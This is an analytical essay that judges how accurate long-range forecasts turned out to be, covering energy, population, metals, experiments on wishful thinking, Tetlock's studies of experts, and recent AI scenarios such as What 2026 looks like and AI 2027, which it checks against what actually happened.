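The campaign group Greenpeace has published a series of scenarios called *Energy [R]evolution* since 2005. They are usually compared with the *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of mostly rich, energy-importing countries. The comparison is easy because Greenpeace used the agency's baseline as its own reference case. In 2011 the UN's climate panel reviewed over 160 energy scenarios and analysed four in depth, including the agency's 2009 baseline and Greenpeace's 2010 scenario, according to Greenpeace's *New IPCC report reveals*.

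CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* (2015), a trade-press comparison, shows that Greenpeace's 2010 scenario for wind capacity almost exactly matched the actual figures, while two of the agency's outlooks for solar power were far too low. The results for 2020 are more mixed.

Greenpeace projected in 2008 that solar panels would generate 386 terawatt-hours in 2020, according to the blog Clear The Air. They generated about 850, so the projection was about 55 per cent too low. The agency's 2009 baseline projected about 80 gigawatts of panels in 2020, which would generate roughly 100 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 90 per cent too low. For wind, the agency expected a little over 400 gigawatts in 2020, but the world had about 740. Greenpeace's main 2010 scenario projected nearly 900, about 20 per cent too high, and its more ambitious scenario was too high by about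 half.

The campaigners' forecasts were closer every time, except perhaps in their most ambitious wind scenario, but on solar power, assuming that past growth would continue would have been more accurate than either side's forecast. The world's solar capacity grew from about 1.3 gigawatts in 2000 to 23 in 2009, or 38 per cent a year. Another 11 years at that rate would have given about 770 gigawatts in 2020, and the actual figure was a little over 700. Forecasters on both sides presumably thought such growth too fast to last. In 1972 the Interior Department made the opposite mistake with energy use, by assuming that a trend would continue when it was about to end.

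Greenpeace was partly right about why solar power grew. Its scenarios relied on government support and falling costs, and both contributed. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere created a market, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the cost of solar electricity fell by more than 80 per cent in the 2010s. But the scenarios were also plans for cutting energy-related carbon dioxide emissions to half their 1990 level by 2050, or by more than 80 per cent in the ambitious version, while closing nuclear plants. Emissions kept rising through most of the decade, and the new panels mostly met growing demand instead of replacing coal.

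The agency can reply that it never forecast 80 gigawatts, because its baseline counted only the policies already in force. American statisticians make the same defence in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), where they write that their projections are "not statements of what will happen" but of what could happen under given assumptions. This defence excuses a miss in any one year, since governments did add subsidies. It's a poor excuse for missing in the same direction in edition after edition, as the agency did with solar power, because a forecaster who has repeatedly seen governments strengthen support can expect them to do so again.

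### Population and food

Paul Ehrlich put the doubling time of the world's population at about 35 years in *The Population Bomb* (1968). At that rate, the 1968 population of about 3.5 billion would reach 6.7 billion in 2000. The United Nations had already made a medium projection for 2000 that was almost exactly right.

| Forecast of world population in 2000 | Billions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1963 assessment, medium | 6.13 | under 1% |
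| United Nations, 1968 assessment, medium | 6.49 | +6% |
| Ehrlich's doubling time, carried forward | 6.7 | +10% |
| *The Limits to Growth* (1972), if growth continued | 7 | +15% |
| *The Global 2000 Report* (1980) | 6.35 | +4% |

(The errors are against a true figure of about 6.1 billion.)

The demographers did best, although their second forecast was less accurate than their first. Part of their success again came from errors cancelling out. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found that UN projections were much more accurate for the world than for single countries, because the countries' errors offset one another. The third row also makes Ehrlich look more accurate than he was, because he expected famine to raise the death rate and disrupt growth.

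Ehrlich's central claim, and his worst error, was that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million in that decade, in Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere. He also wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. By then India had about 170 million more, and it was growing enough grain to feed its people at least as well as before. He was roughly right about population but wrong about food, which fits Wise's finding that people foresee a change better than its effects.

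Ehrlich has said that the book's warning helped to prevent the famine it described, but farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new high-yielding wheat when the book came out, and India had a record harvest in 1968. Plant breeders had begun developing the wheat in Mexico in the 1940s. Ehrlich may have encouraged later spending on family planning, but that spending came too late to have prevented famine in the 1970s.

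Official forecasters were also too pessimistic about food. *The Global 2000 Report*, produced by government agencies, projected that real food prices would double between 1970 and 2000. The economist Julian Simon and Herman Kahn, who both campaigned against such pessimism, replied in *The Resourceful Earth* (1984) that food and raw materials would keep getting cheaper. Real food prices in 2000 were well below their 1970 level, so the advocates were right about the direction. But Simon and Kahn had four more years of evidence, and by 1984 prices had already fallen a long way from their mid-1970s peak.

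### Metals

In 1980 Simon offered to bet that any raw material would become cheaper, and let his opponents choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay them any increase in the total value after inflation, and they would pay him any decrease. All five metals fell in real price. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the $1,000 basket had lost 58 per cent of its real value.

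Simon won clearly, but the bet was a weak test of who understood metals. The prices of the five metals tend to move together, so the bet was closer to one prediction than to five independent ones. Prices in 1980 were high after a decade of shortages, and tin crashed in 1985 when an international agreement to support its price collapsed. In *Luck or skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet over the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won more than 60 per cent of them. Simon argued that people respond to scarcity by finding new deposits and substitutes, which explains the long run well but not much of what happened during the bet. Both men were campaigners, so we can't tell from the bet whether advocates are worse than neutral forecasters.

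Five years later Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air and farmland per person. Simon declined, because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. Both sides had sensible reasons for their choices, and each would probably have won a bet on its own list.

The same disagreement appears in two books of the 1970s. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that if consumption kept growing, known reserves of copper would last 21 years and those of oil 20. With reserves five times as large, copper would last 48 years. Kahn, William Brown and Leon Martel answered in *The Next 200 Years* (1976) that about 95 per cent of world metal demand was for a few metals, such as iron and aluminium, that would practically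 never run out.

Kahn's side was right about the metals. Known copper reserves were larger in 2000 than in 1970, despite 30 years of mining, because companies look for new deposits only as they need them. Craig and colleagues trace the error in *The Limits to Growth* to its model, which treated resources as fixed stocks that could only shrink. When critics changed the model to allow for substitution and innovation, it no longer tended to collapse. The book did much better on carbon dioxide, extending the trend to about 380 parts per million in 2000, about 3 per cent above the true figure of 370, though Roger Revelle's simpler extrapolation in the 1960s was closer.

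The main question, whether growth ends in collapse, is still unresolved. Meadows and colleagues expected a decline in the twenty-first century if nothing changed. Kahn and his co-authors expected growth to slow gently as people became richer, with world population reaching 15 billion by 2176, give or take a factor of two. The UN now expects population to peak at about 10 billion in the 2080s, which is within that very wide range.

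Later researchers have compared the model with data. Graham Turner, of Australia's national research agency, found in 2008 that the world from 1970 to 2000 had followed the model's standard run, in which the economy and population later collapse. Gaya Herrington's 2021 update found that two other versions matched the data best. One ends in collapse and the other in a mild decline, but they had barely diverged by 2020, so the data couldn't be used to choose between them. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model to recent data, and it still predicted an end to growth, a few years later than the original had. Because of the refitting, the new version's agreement with past data doesn't count as a success for the 1972 forecast.

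### Steady biases in official forecasts

Some official forecasts were themselves advocacy. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 chart from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, as designed to sell reactors by showing steady growth in electricity demand. President Nixon's Project Independence of 1973 came with a graph of oil imports falling to zero by 1980. Little or no analysis supported the graph, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

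More often the forecasters seem to have believed their numbers and shared an assumption. Every forecast of energy use in 2000 that Lane describes in a review of 21 reports was too high, from the Ford Foundation's 100 quads to the 200 of Westinghouse and the oil industry. If the errors had been independent, some forecasts would have been too low. Consulting many institutions therefore gave little protection against error, because most of them had extrapolated the same past trend. The industry had an interest in a high number, and so did official planners who feared blackouts more than idle power stations.

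Elaborate models can hide such assumptions. In the early 1980s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, published global energy projections that had taken several years and millions of dollars to produce. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced the results almost exactly using some of the study's input assumptions and a hand calculator. He concluded that the projections were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis".

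The Oak Ridge institute published one of the decade's lowest forecasts of total energy use, although a high one would have suited both its director and its funder. The director, Alvin Weinberg, had spent his career developing nuclear reactors, and the money came from the agency that ran the government's reactor research. The institute expected about half of all primary energy to go into making electricity by 2000, much of it from nuclear power, but the actual share was below 40 per cent. Weinberg and Lovins were almost equally accurate on the total, and each was too optimistic about the kind of energy he favoured.

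Official errors are at least easier to correct, because agencies keep forecasting the same quantities and sometimes check their forecasts. Sherwin, Henrion and Azevedo (2018) tested whether American energy use had become harder to predict by measuring how often the government's old projections were badly wrong. They found that extreme errors were more common in the decade to 2014 than in the two decades before. Advocates rarely publish such a series, though Greenpeace published comparable scenarios for years.

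### Which cases people remember

All of these cases are famous because an outsider was strikingly right or strikingly wrong. Outsiders who are wrong by an ordinary amount do not become famous for it, and neither do officials who are about right. If 30 outsiders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of coming within a few per cent of some future number, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one will do so and get the credit.

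In the early 1980s, Martin Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade the decade's main studies from A to E. Supporters of nuclear power and growth gave Lovins's study an E for quality, while environmentally minded specialists gave it an A minus. For attention, both groups gave it an A, and both gave a D to the study that the growth-minded group rated highest and to one other. Greenberger's team observed that the studies most widely regarded as good tended to be uncontroversial, and so attracted less notice than those with "striking and fiery conclusions".

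Each side also cites its own successes. The anti-nuclear group NIRS says that Greenpeace's projections have been consistently more accurate than those of governments and investment analysts, which is true of solar power but false of the ambitious wind scenario. Forecasters seldom correct such claims, and Koomey and colleagues complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely look back at their old work at all.

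Lane's collection is the best defence against this problem, because he made it before anyone knew the answer. In it, the bodies most worried about the environment did tend to be closer. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality proposed a plan that would use 121 quads, 22 per cent too many, while the physicist Edward Teller, a champion of nuclear power, set a target of 170, which was 72 per cent too many. But they were closer because people needed less energy over the next 25 years than expected, and Teller's target would have looked better if people had needed more.

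Ehrlich and Lovins were both protégés of David Brower. When Brower ran the Sierra Club, he encouraged Ehrlich to write *The Population Bomb*. He then founded Friends of the Earth, for which Lovins worked. Bryce (2007), a critic of Lovins, describes how Lovins and Brower met in the early 1970s. Both Ehrlich and Lovins wanted people to consume less of the planet's resources, and both thought the official view complacent. Lovins correctly predicted that technology would save energy faster than officials expected, while Ehrlich wrongly predicted that it would fail to feed people. A reader in 1976 could not have worked out which of them to believe from knowing that they were advocates, or even which cause they served.

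## What experiments and tournaments show about motive and accuracy

Lovins and Ehrlich both campaigned, and only one was right about the main point, but campaigning might still make forecasts worse on average. Wanting an outcome can make it look likelier than the evidence warrants, which psychologists call wishful thinking or the desirability bias. It can also lead a forecaster to look harder for favourable evidence than unfavourable, or to round every doubtful number in the convenient direction. Raising three factors by 20 per cent each inflates their product by 73 per cent. Forecasters who sell books or lectures are also tempted to exaggerate, because startling forecasts draw more attention than sober ones.

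Luu cites Kurzweil's claim that computing was improving faster than exponentially as an example of rounding up. Kurzweil plotted points from the silicon era with one much older point, from when components were shrinking along a different curve. The old point made the fitted line bend upward, and he extended the bend into the future, although chip engineers widely expected performance gains to slow. But the example does not show that a motive caused the error, because someone with nothing to sell could have held the same theory and drawn the same line.

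### Experiments that assign the wish

Before the American election of 1932, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 per cent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. This may have been wishful thinking, but some voters may also have backed the man they thought would win, and others may have heard mostly good news about their own candidate. Experimenters avoid this ambiguity by deciding at random which outcome each person will want.

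In an experiment that Marks published in 1951, children drew cards from packs and said beforehand whether they expected a picture. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Irwin repeated the game with university students in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61 per cent expected a marked card when it would win points and 48 per cent when it would lose them.

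Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, found 17 reports of such experiments and combined the comparable results.

| What people had to state | Setting | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it would happen | Games of chance | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| How likely it was | Games of chance | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations (none) |
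| How likely it was | Contests between people or firms | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations (small) |

The first row means that if half of a group would predict an outcome when they did not want it, about 69 per cent would predict it when they wanted it. The effect almost vanished when people had to state a probability. In a card game they know the proportion of marked cards and can repeat it, whereas what they want can still influence a yes-or-no answer.

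That explanation can't be complete, because the same difference appears when nobody supplies the odds. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues gave people a reason to prefer one side in a close basketball game or endurance race, then showed them most of it. They then asked some people who would win and others who was more likely to win. Both questions had the same two possible answers, but preferences affected answers to the first more. In one experiment, the extra bias came from people whose favourite was the less likely winner. Park and colleagues also cite a study of oil-industry experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chances below 30 per cent.

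Most forecasts in popular books about the future are flat statements of what will happen, without probabilities, and wishful thinking distorts that kind of forecast most. Kahn and Wiener's list of "very likely" innovations comes closer to giving probabilities, but "very likely" is vague enough that wishful thinking could affect it too.

Wishes also affect predictions more when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues assigned students to a blue or a yellow team and asked them to predict races between toy cars. Students favoured their own team's car, particularly when the two cars looked equally fast. In a computer version, people judged which of two robots had more squares of a given colour. Being on a robot's team made people about 13 percentage points more likely to predict it would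 win when the squares alone decided the winner, and about 20 points more likely when chance also played a part.

In another experiment, Bar-Hillel and Budescu offered people lottery tickets if the Dow Jones index moved by 20 points in a week, or if it did not, and the offer did not change their estimates. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2008), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised people money if a particular football team won, and those people rated its chances higher. But drawing attention to a team without offering money had a similar effect. If attention alone is enough, an economist who spends years studying one technology may overrate it for the same reason its promoter does.

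### Whether feedback and money remove the bias

For *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) asked American football fans to predict every game of a 17-week season. They paid for accuracy and posted everyone's earnings each week. The 386 regular respondents predicted that their favourite teams would win about 69 per cent of their games, but those teams won only half. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks, and it remained after adjusting for the strength of the teams and how well each fan knew them.

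The fans' predictions about their favourite teams followed the actual results more closely as the season went on, but stayed too hopeful overall. Strueder and Park, in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, found two processes that could produce this pattern. People needed less evidence before predicting the outcome they wanted, and they more readily interpreted new evidence as supporting it.

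Fear produces the same kind of error as hope. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns on a screen. In the first, participants were worse at recognising patterns that meant a possible electric shock. The threat of losing money had a similar effect. Larger bonuses for correct answers, 200 times larger in one experiment, did not reduce the bias when the pattern appeared only briefly. They did reduce it in a dot-counting task in which people could take their time, but only for those who worked harder. When the pattern meant a possible gain, participants were slightly pessimistic.

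The last two studies suggest that paying for accuracy helps mainly when forecasters can use the extra effort to get better evidence. They also make it harder to explain Ehrlich's forecasts as wishful thinking, since people tend to play down outcomes they dread and he did the opposite. Seeking attention or hoping to provoke action fits him better. *Our Predictions About Future Events Affect People's Impressions*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), uses party supporters who voice pessimism about an election as its example of people forecasting against their own wishes.

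### From a football season to thirty years

Nobody can run these experiments over thirty years, but there are reasons to think the bias would be larger in a long-range book. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people restrain their wishful thinking when they expect to find out whether they were right. Few people who write books about the distant future can expect that, and Kahn died in 1983, 17 years before most of his forecasts fell due. Evidence about the distant future is also weak and ambiguous, which leaves more room for wishful thinking.

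However, experiments give participants an arbitrary preference minutes before they make a forecast, whereas advocates choose their cause, often after concluding that it will succeed. Kurzweil may have founded AI companies because he already expected AI to progress quickly. In that case, his stake would result from his forecast, and removing it would not improve the forecast.

The small size of the wishful-thinking bias in experiments is another reason to doubt that it explains the failures of famous books. If a forecaster's stated probability is too high by b, the expected Brier score rises by b². In two dart-throwing experiments that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed, the two teams' estimates of the same result differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. A bias of ten points adds only 0.01 to a Brier score. If Kahn and Wiener were 92.5 per cent sure of the items on their list, of which 45 per cent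 came true, they were about 47 points too confident, which adds about 0.23. Wishes of the strength that experimenters can create would explain very little of that increase.

### Tetlock's experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected probability forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. The events they forecast were mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or a simple extension of past rates for leaders' departures, policy changes and economic indicators. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the summary, often given by reviewers, that the book showed experts did no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

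The experts' accuracy depended more on how they reasoned than on their opinions. Whether they were on the left or the right, or optimists or pessimists, made little difference. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them between two types from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory and gave more extreme probabilities. Foxes combined several explanations, doubted themselves more, and were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on longer-range forecasts in their own specialities.

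The experts whom the news media consulted most were more overconfident in their forecasts than their lesser-known colleagues. Fame may encourage overconfidence, but editors also prefer guests with a clear, bold story, so forecasters with one big idea ("hedgehogs") may become famous more often. Either would make popular futurism a poor sample of what well-informed people expect. Tetlock's evidence against hedgehogs is stronger than Luu's because Tetlock collected the forecasts before anyone knew the results.

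Still, hedgehogs and advocates are different groups. Lovins had one big idea, energy efficiency, and his forecast of total energy use was close. The study suggests that advocacy hurts accuracy when it makes people cling to one explanation, and that people with no stake in the outcome, such as an economist who forces everything into one model, can make the same mistake.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

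A side project of the same research is the closest thing to a long-range test of experts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups to estimate the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts in 2022, counting people as experts if the subject was a large part of their professional work.

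| Subject | Experts' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New declared nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The scores look excellent partly because change was rare. Within 25 years, change had occurred in about 12 per cent of the questions about nuclear powers and about 23 per cent of those about borders. Even so, the nuclear experts did better than a rule that always forecast the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

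The study also tested whether experts raise more false alarms than others. Tetlock and colleagues expected them to, because experts gain importance if people believe their subject is dangerous. On nuclear weapons, experts raised fewer. When they gave a country a better-than-even chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. On borders, both groups on average underestimated the risk of change.

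The results come from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with no step between 0 and 10 per cent. Tetlock had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, but few questions about technology concern subjects that change so slowly.

On a question from 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2022 at 11 per cent on average, and the others put it at 18 per cent. The experts scored better because no such war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. Warnings like these are hard to grade because a single outcome can't settle which estimate was wiser.

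### What scoring changed

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with thousands of volunteers as the Good Judgment Project. The questions were about world events, most of which would be resolved within a year, and every forecaster received Brier scores. Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that less than an hour of probability training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2015) account of a talk by Tetlock, the project also gained from putting people in teams and giving more weight to the best forecasters. It moved the group's average forecast further from 50 per cent too, because averages tend to be too cautious.

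The football fans also received scores every week and stayed biased, so feedback alone does not seem to explain the difference. The project used the scores to find the people who made the smallest errors and then relied on them more. Publishing has no equivalent step, so a futurist whose predictions failed in one book can still sell the next. Luu observes that poor forecasters often advertise the new book with the few old predictions that came true.

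### Promoters of large projects

Promoters of railways, bridges and tunnels have a motive to make their projects look cheap and popular. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, the average overrun across the whole sample was 28 per cent, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. In a second study (2005), they found that new railways carried on average about half the passengers forecast, while new roads carried slightly more traffic than forecast. They attributed much of the error to deliberate misrepresentation, because honest mistakes should have shrunk as forecasters learned.

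Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) showed that selection could produce a similar pattern without deception. If ten railways would each cost $1 billion, honest engineers' estimates range from $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion, and the government builds the three that look cheapest, all three will go over budget even though the ten estimates were right on average. Publishers and readers may likewise favor books that make the most exciting of many honest guesses about the future.

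Independent forecasts seem to be better, though the evidence is thinner. The rating agency Standard & Poor's found in 2002 that traffic forecasts for toll roads were too high on average, but that those commissioned by banks, which lose money if a road fails, were less inflated than others. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) found a similar bias among stock analysts. Those whose employers were selling a company's shares gave higher forecasts of its long-run growth than unaffiliated analysts did, but their forecasts of its near-term earnings were generally no higher. The bias appeared in the forecasts that nobody could check for years, and forecasts made thirty years ahead have the same problem.

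### Detached institutions have motives too

An institution with no cause to promote can still sacrifice accuracy to look respectable. Critics of Karnofsky's verdict on the science-fiction writers argued that think tanks and consultancies probably forecast somewhat worse than Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because they write to look sound. One critic cited a report on nanotechnology that opened with a government definition and then reasoned from a looser idea of the subject. Much of its discussion of feasibility covered two official reviews, which the critic considered products of academic politics. Others replied that the report's funder had investigated some very strange subjects, and that the novelists' motive to entertain was even stronger.

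David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) measured a related effect in published forecasts of the American economy. Independent forecasting firms, which gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while forecasters at banks and industrial companies stayed closer to it. The desire for attention thus pushes forecasters away from the consensus, while the desire for respectability draws them towards it. Seeking respectability produces better forecasts when the consensus is sound, but in the early 1970s it led one institution after another to forecast far too much energy use for 2000.

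### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts are hard to grade because people acted on them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that turned the trend into a schedule. Moore said in 1996 that the prediction had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. Luu, who followed the roadmaps at the time, recalls companies racing to beat them, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential. Engineers expected that burst to be temporary, but it appeared to lend some support to Kurzweil's theory.

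A warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer. Rowland campaigned for a ban. The United States banned most uses in sprays in 1978, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been lost by 2065. The actual loss outside the polar regions has been a few per cent.

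Rowland's ozone warning meets the conditions a grader should set before excusing a missed forecast. Governments acted because of it and in time, and other researchers have estimated what would have happened otherwise. Ehrlich's famine warning does not meet them, because farmers had begun planting the new wheat before his book appeared. Graders should also check whether forecasters influenced the outcomes of forecasts that came true. Moore's company helped make his forecast come true, whereas O'Neill's prediction of space colonies could not bring them about. A hit rate ignores this influence, so it would give Moore too much credit for foresight and Rowland too little.

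## AI scenarios written since 2021, checked against events

Since 2021, several writers on AI have published forecasts detailed enough to check year by year. Three suit this comparison because they were written for different purposes. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021), as realistic a history of the next five years as he could manage. He later led the team that wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The team describes it as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and says it aims at predictive accuracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 to argue for a national policy, then started an investment fund of the same name.

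Kokotajlo's first scenario is descriptive and Aschenbrenner's essay is advocacy. The stated purpose of *AI 2027* is descriptive, but its authors also want to influence how AI develops. They hoped to start a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures", one of them had founded a group that campaigned for AI regulation, and the team has since published its own plan, *AI 2040*.

### *What 2026 looks like*

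Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier years had happened as he described. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly. The table lists his main claims.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn models larger in scope than GPT-3 into chatbots that people pay for because they are fun | Mostly right; ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a paid version three months later |
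| 2023 | Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue repays it within about a year | Right in substance; training runs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars are not coming soon | Doubtful; Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities by 2024 |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Close |
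| 2024 | Excitement fades and the chip shortage eases | Wrong on both |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
| 2024 | Campaigns and foreign governments flood the internet with AI propaganda, and chatbots nudge users' opinions | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers gain more by letting models work longer before answering than by enlarging them | Right |
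| 2025 | AI matches expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy | Happened in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work, without speeding up world growth | Right so far |
| 2026 | Assistants become companions that play video games with their users | Wrong |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |

Jonny Spicer graded the claims for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Of 35 predictions, he judged 19 totally correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. (His own totals row misprints the last two figures.) The hit rate was 54 per cent, or 73 per cent without the ambiguous items. Spicer used the same scale that Arb Research had used for the science-fiction writers, on which Asimov's corresponding rates were 35 and 44 per cent. He called the comparison somewhat unfair because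 Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo's accuracy also fell as he looked further ahead, from seven right out of nine for 2022 to five out of ten for 2023 and seven out of 16 for 2024.

Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. When he had a language model without web access grade the 2022 and 2023 claims, its scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Spicer ranked the forecast that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive, but Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk counted it partly as a miss when she interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), because companies did train some bigger models that year.

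Most graders think the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. This was Spicer's impression, and *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found the same after checking the scenario claim by claim. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. In 2021 many technology companies were using their moderation rules to influence public debate, and he expected AI to make them better at it until their opponents built a separate internet. Instead, such moderation became unfashionable, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. Kokotajlo had assumed that the political trend would continue, as he had with the growth of training runs, but the political trend reversed within a few years.

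Collier offered a different explanation. Models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many political questions, apparently because they learn from similar texts, and developers have found it hard to push them towards a party line. Neither explanation is well tested. The people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, and Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be anywhere between negligible and as large as he predicted. So "mostly wrong" is the best available verdict on the propaganda forecast, but it is less certain than the one on chatbots. The forecast of a split internet is easier to judge, because nobody built the separate Christian system of email, payments and social media that Kokotajlo described.

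The division between technical and political forecasts is not perfect. Kokotajlo foresaw the chip controls, which were a political decision. He also mentioned "Harris' election" in 2024 in passing. Kamala Harris became the Democratic candidate, which was far from certain in 2021, but she lost. Some of his clearest misses concerned industry. He expected many new chip factories to end the shortage by 2024, but most of those under construction ran late. Spicer found seven that had opened since 2022, none of which could make the most advanced chips. Kokotajlo attributed the video-game error to not doing the arithmetic, since a model has to process a lot of visual data to follow a game and few customers would pay for it.

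Kokotajlo's score would mean more with a baseline. In *What 2026 looks like*, he challenged critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate, and nobody seems to have done so. Some of his hits came from extending trends in the growth of training runs, which he knew from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's work. A well-informed AI researcher might have expected much of the rest. The scenario also became famous because it did well, while scenarios from 2021 that went wrong have not had similar publicity. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he "got it all right", before listing exceptions.

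### How the authors of *AI 2027* measure its pace

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) how fast real events are progressing relative to the story, rather than counting hits and misses. A score of 100 per cent means that a quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 50 per cent means half as fast.

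In the scenario, the leading company's value rose from $300 billion at publication in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, taking about six months instead of two or three, and the authors scored valuation at 44 per cent of the scenario's pace. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against $18 billion in the scenario.

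The accuracy of the software forecasts depended on the measure. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. Another measure is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80 per cent of the time. Progress on this measure was 104 per cent as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 66 per cent as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error.

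Lifland and Kokotajlo then had to combine the results into one number.

| How they averaged | Pace |
|---|---|
| By category | 58 to 66% |
| By single prediction, mean | 75% |
| By single prediction, median | 84% |

The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If, for example, those seven ran at 100 per cent and the other eight, spread over four categories, ran at 50 per cent, the average would be 73 per cent across the 15 predictions but 60 per cent across the five categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category so that computing power would not count for nearly half of the result, and settled on 65 per cent, the lowest of the available figures. Their reason is sensible, since what matters most is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

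The choice matters for dates, because the authors use the pace to update their forecasts:

Time in the real world = time in the scenario ÷ pace

A milestone 20 months into the story would take 24 months at 84 per cent of the scenario's pace, 27 at 75 per cent and 34 at 58 per cent. The choice of averaging method alone can therefore move a forecast by ten months.

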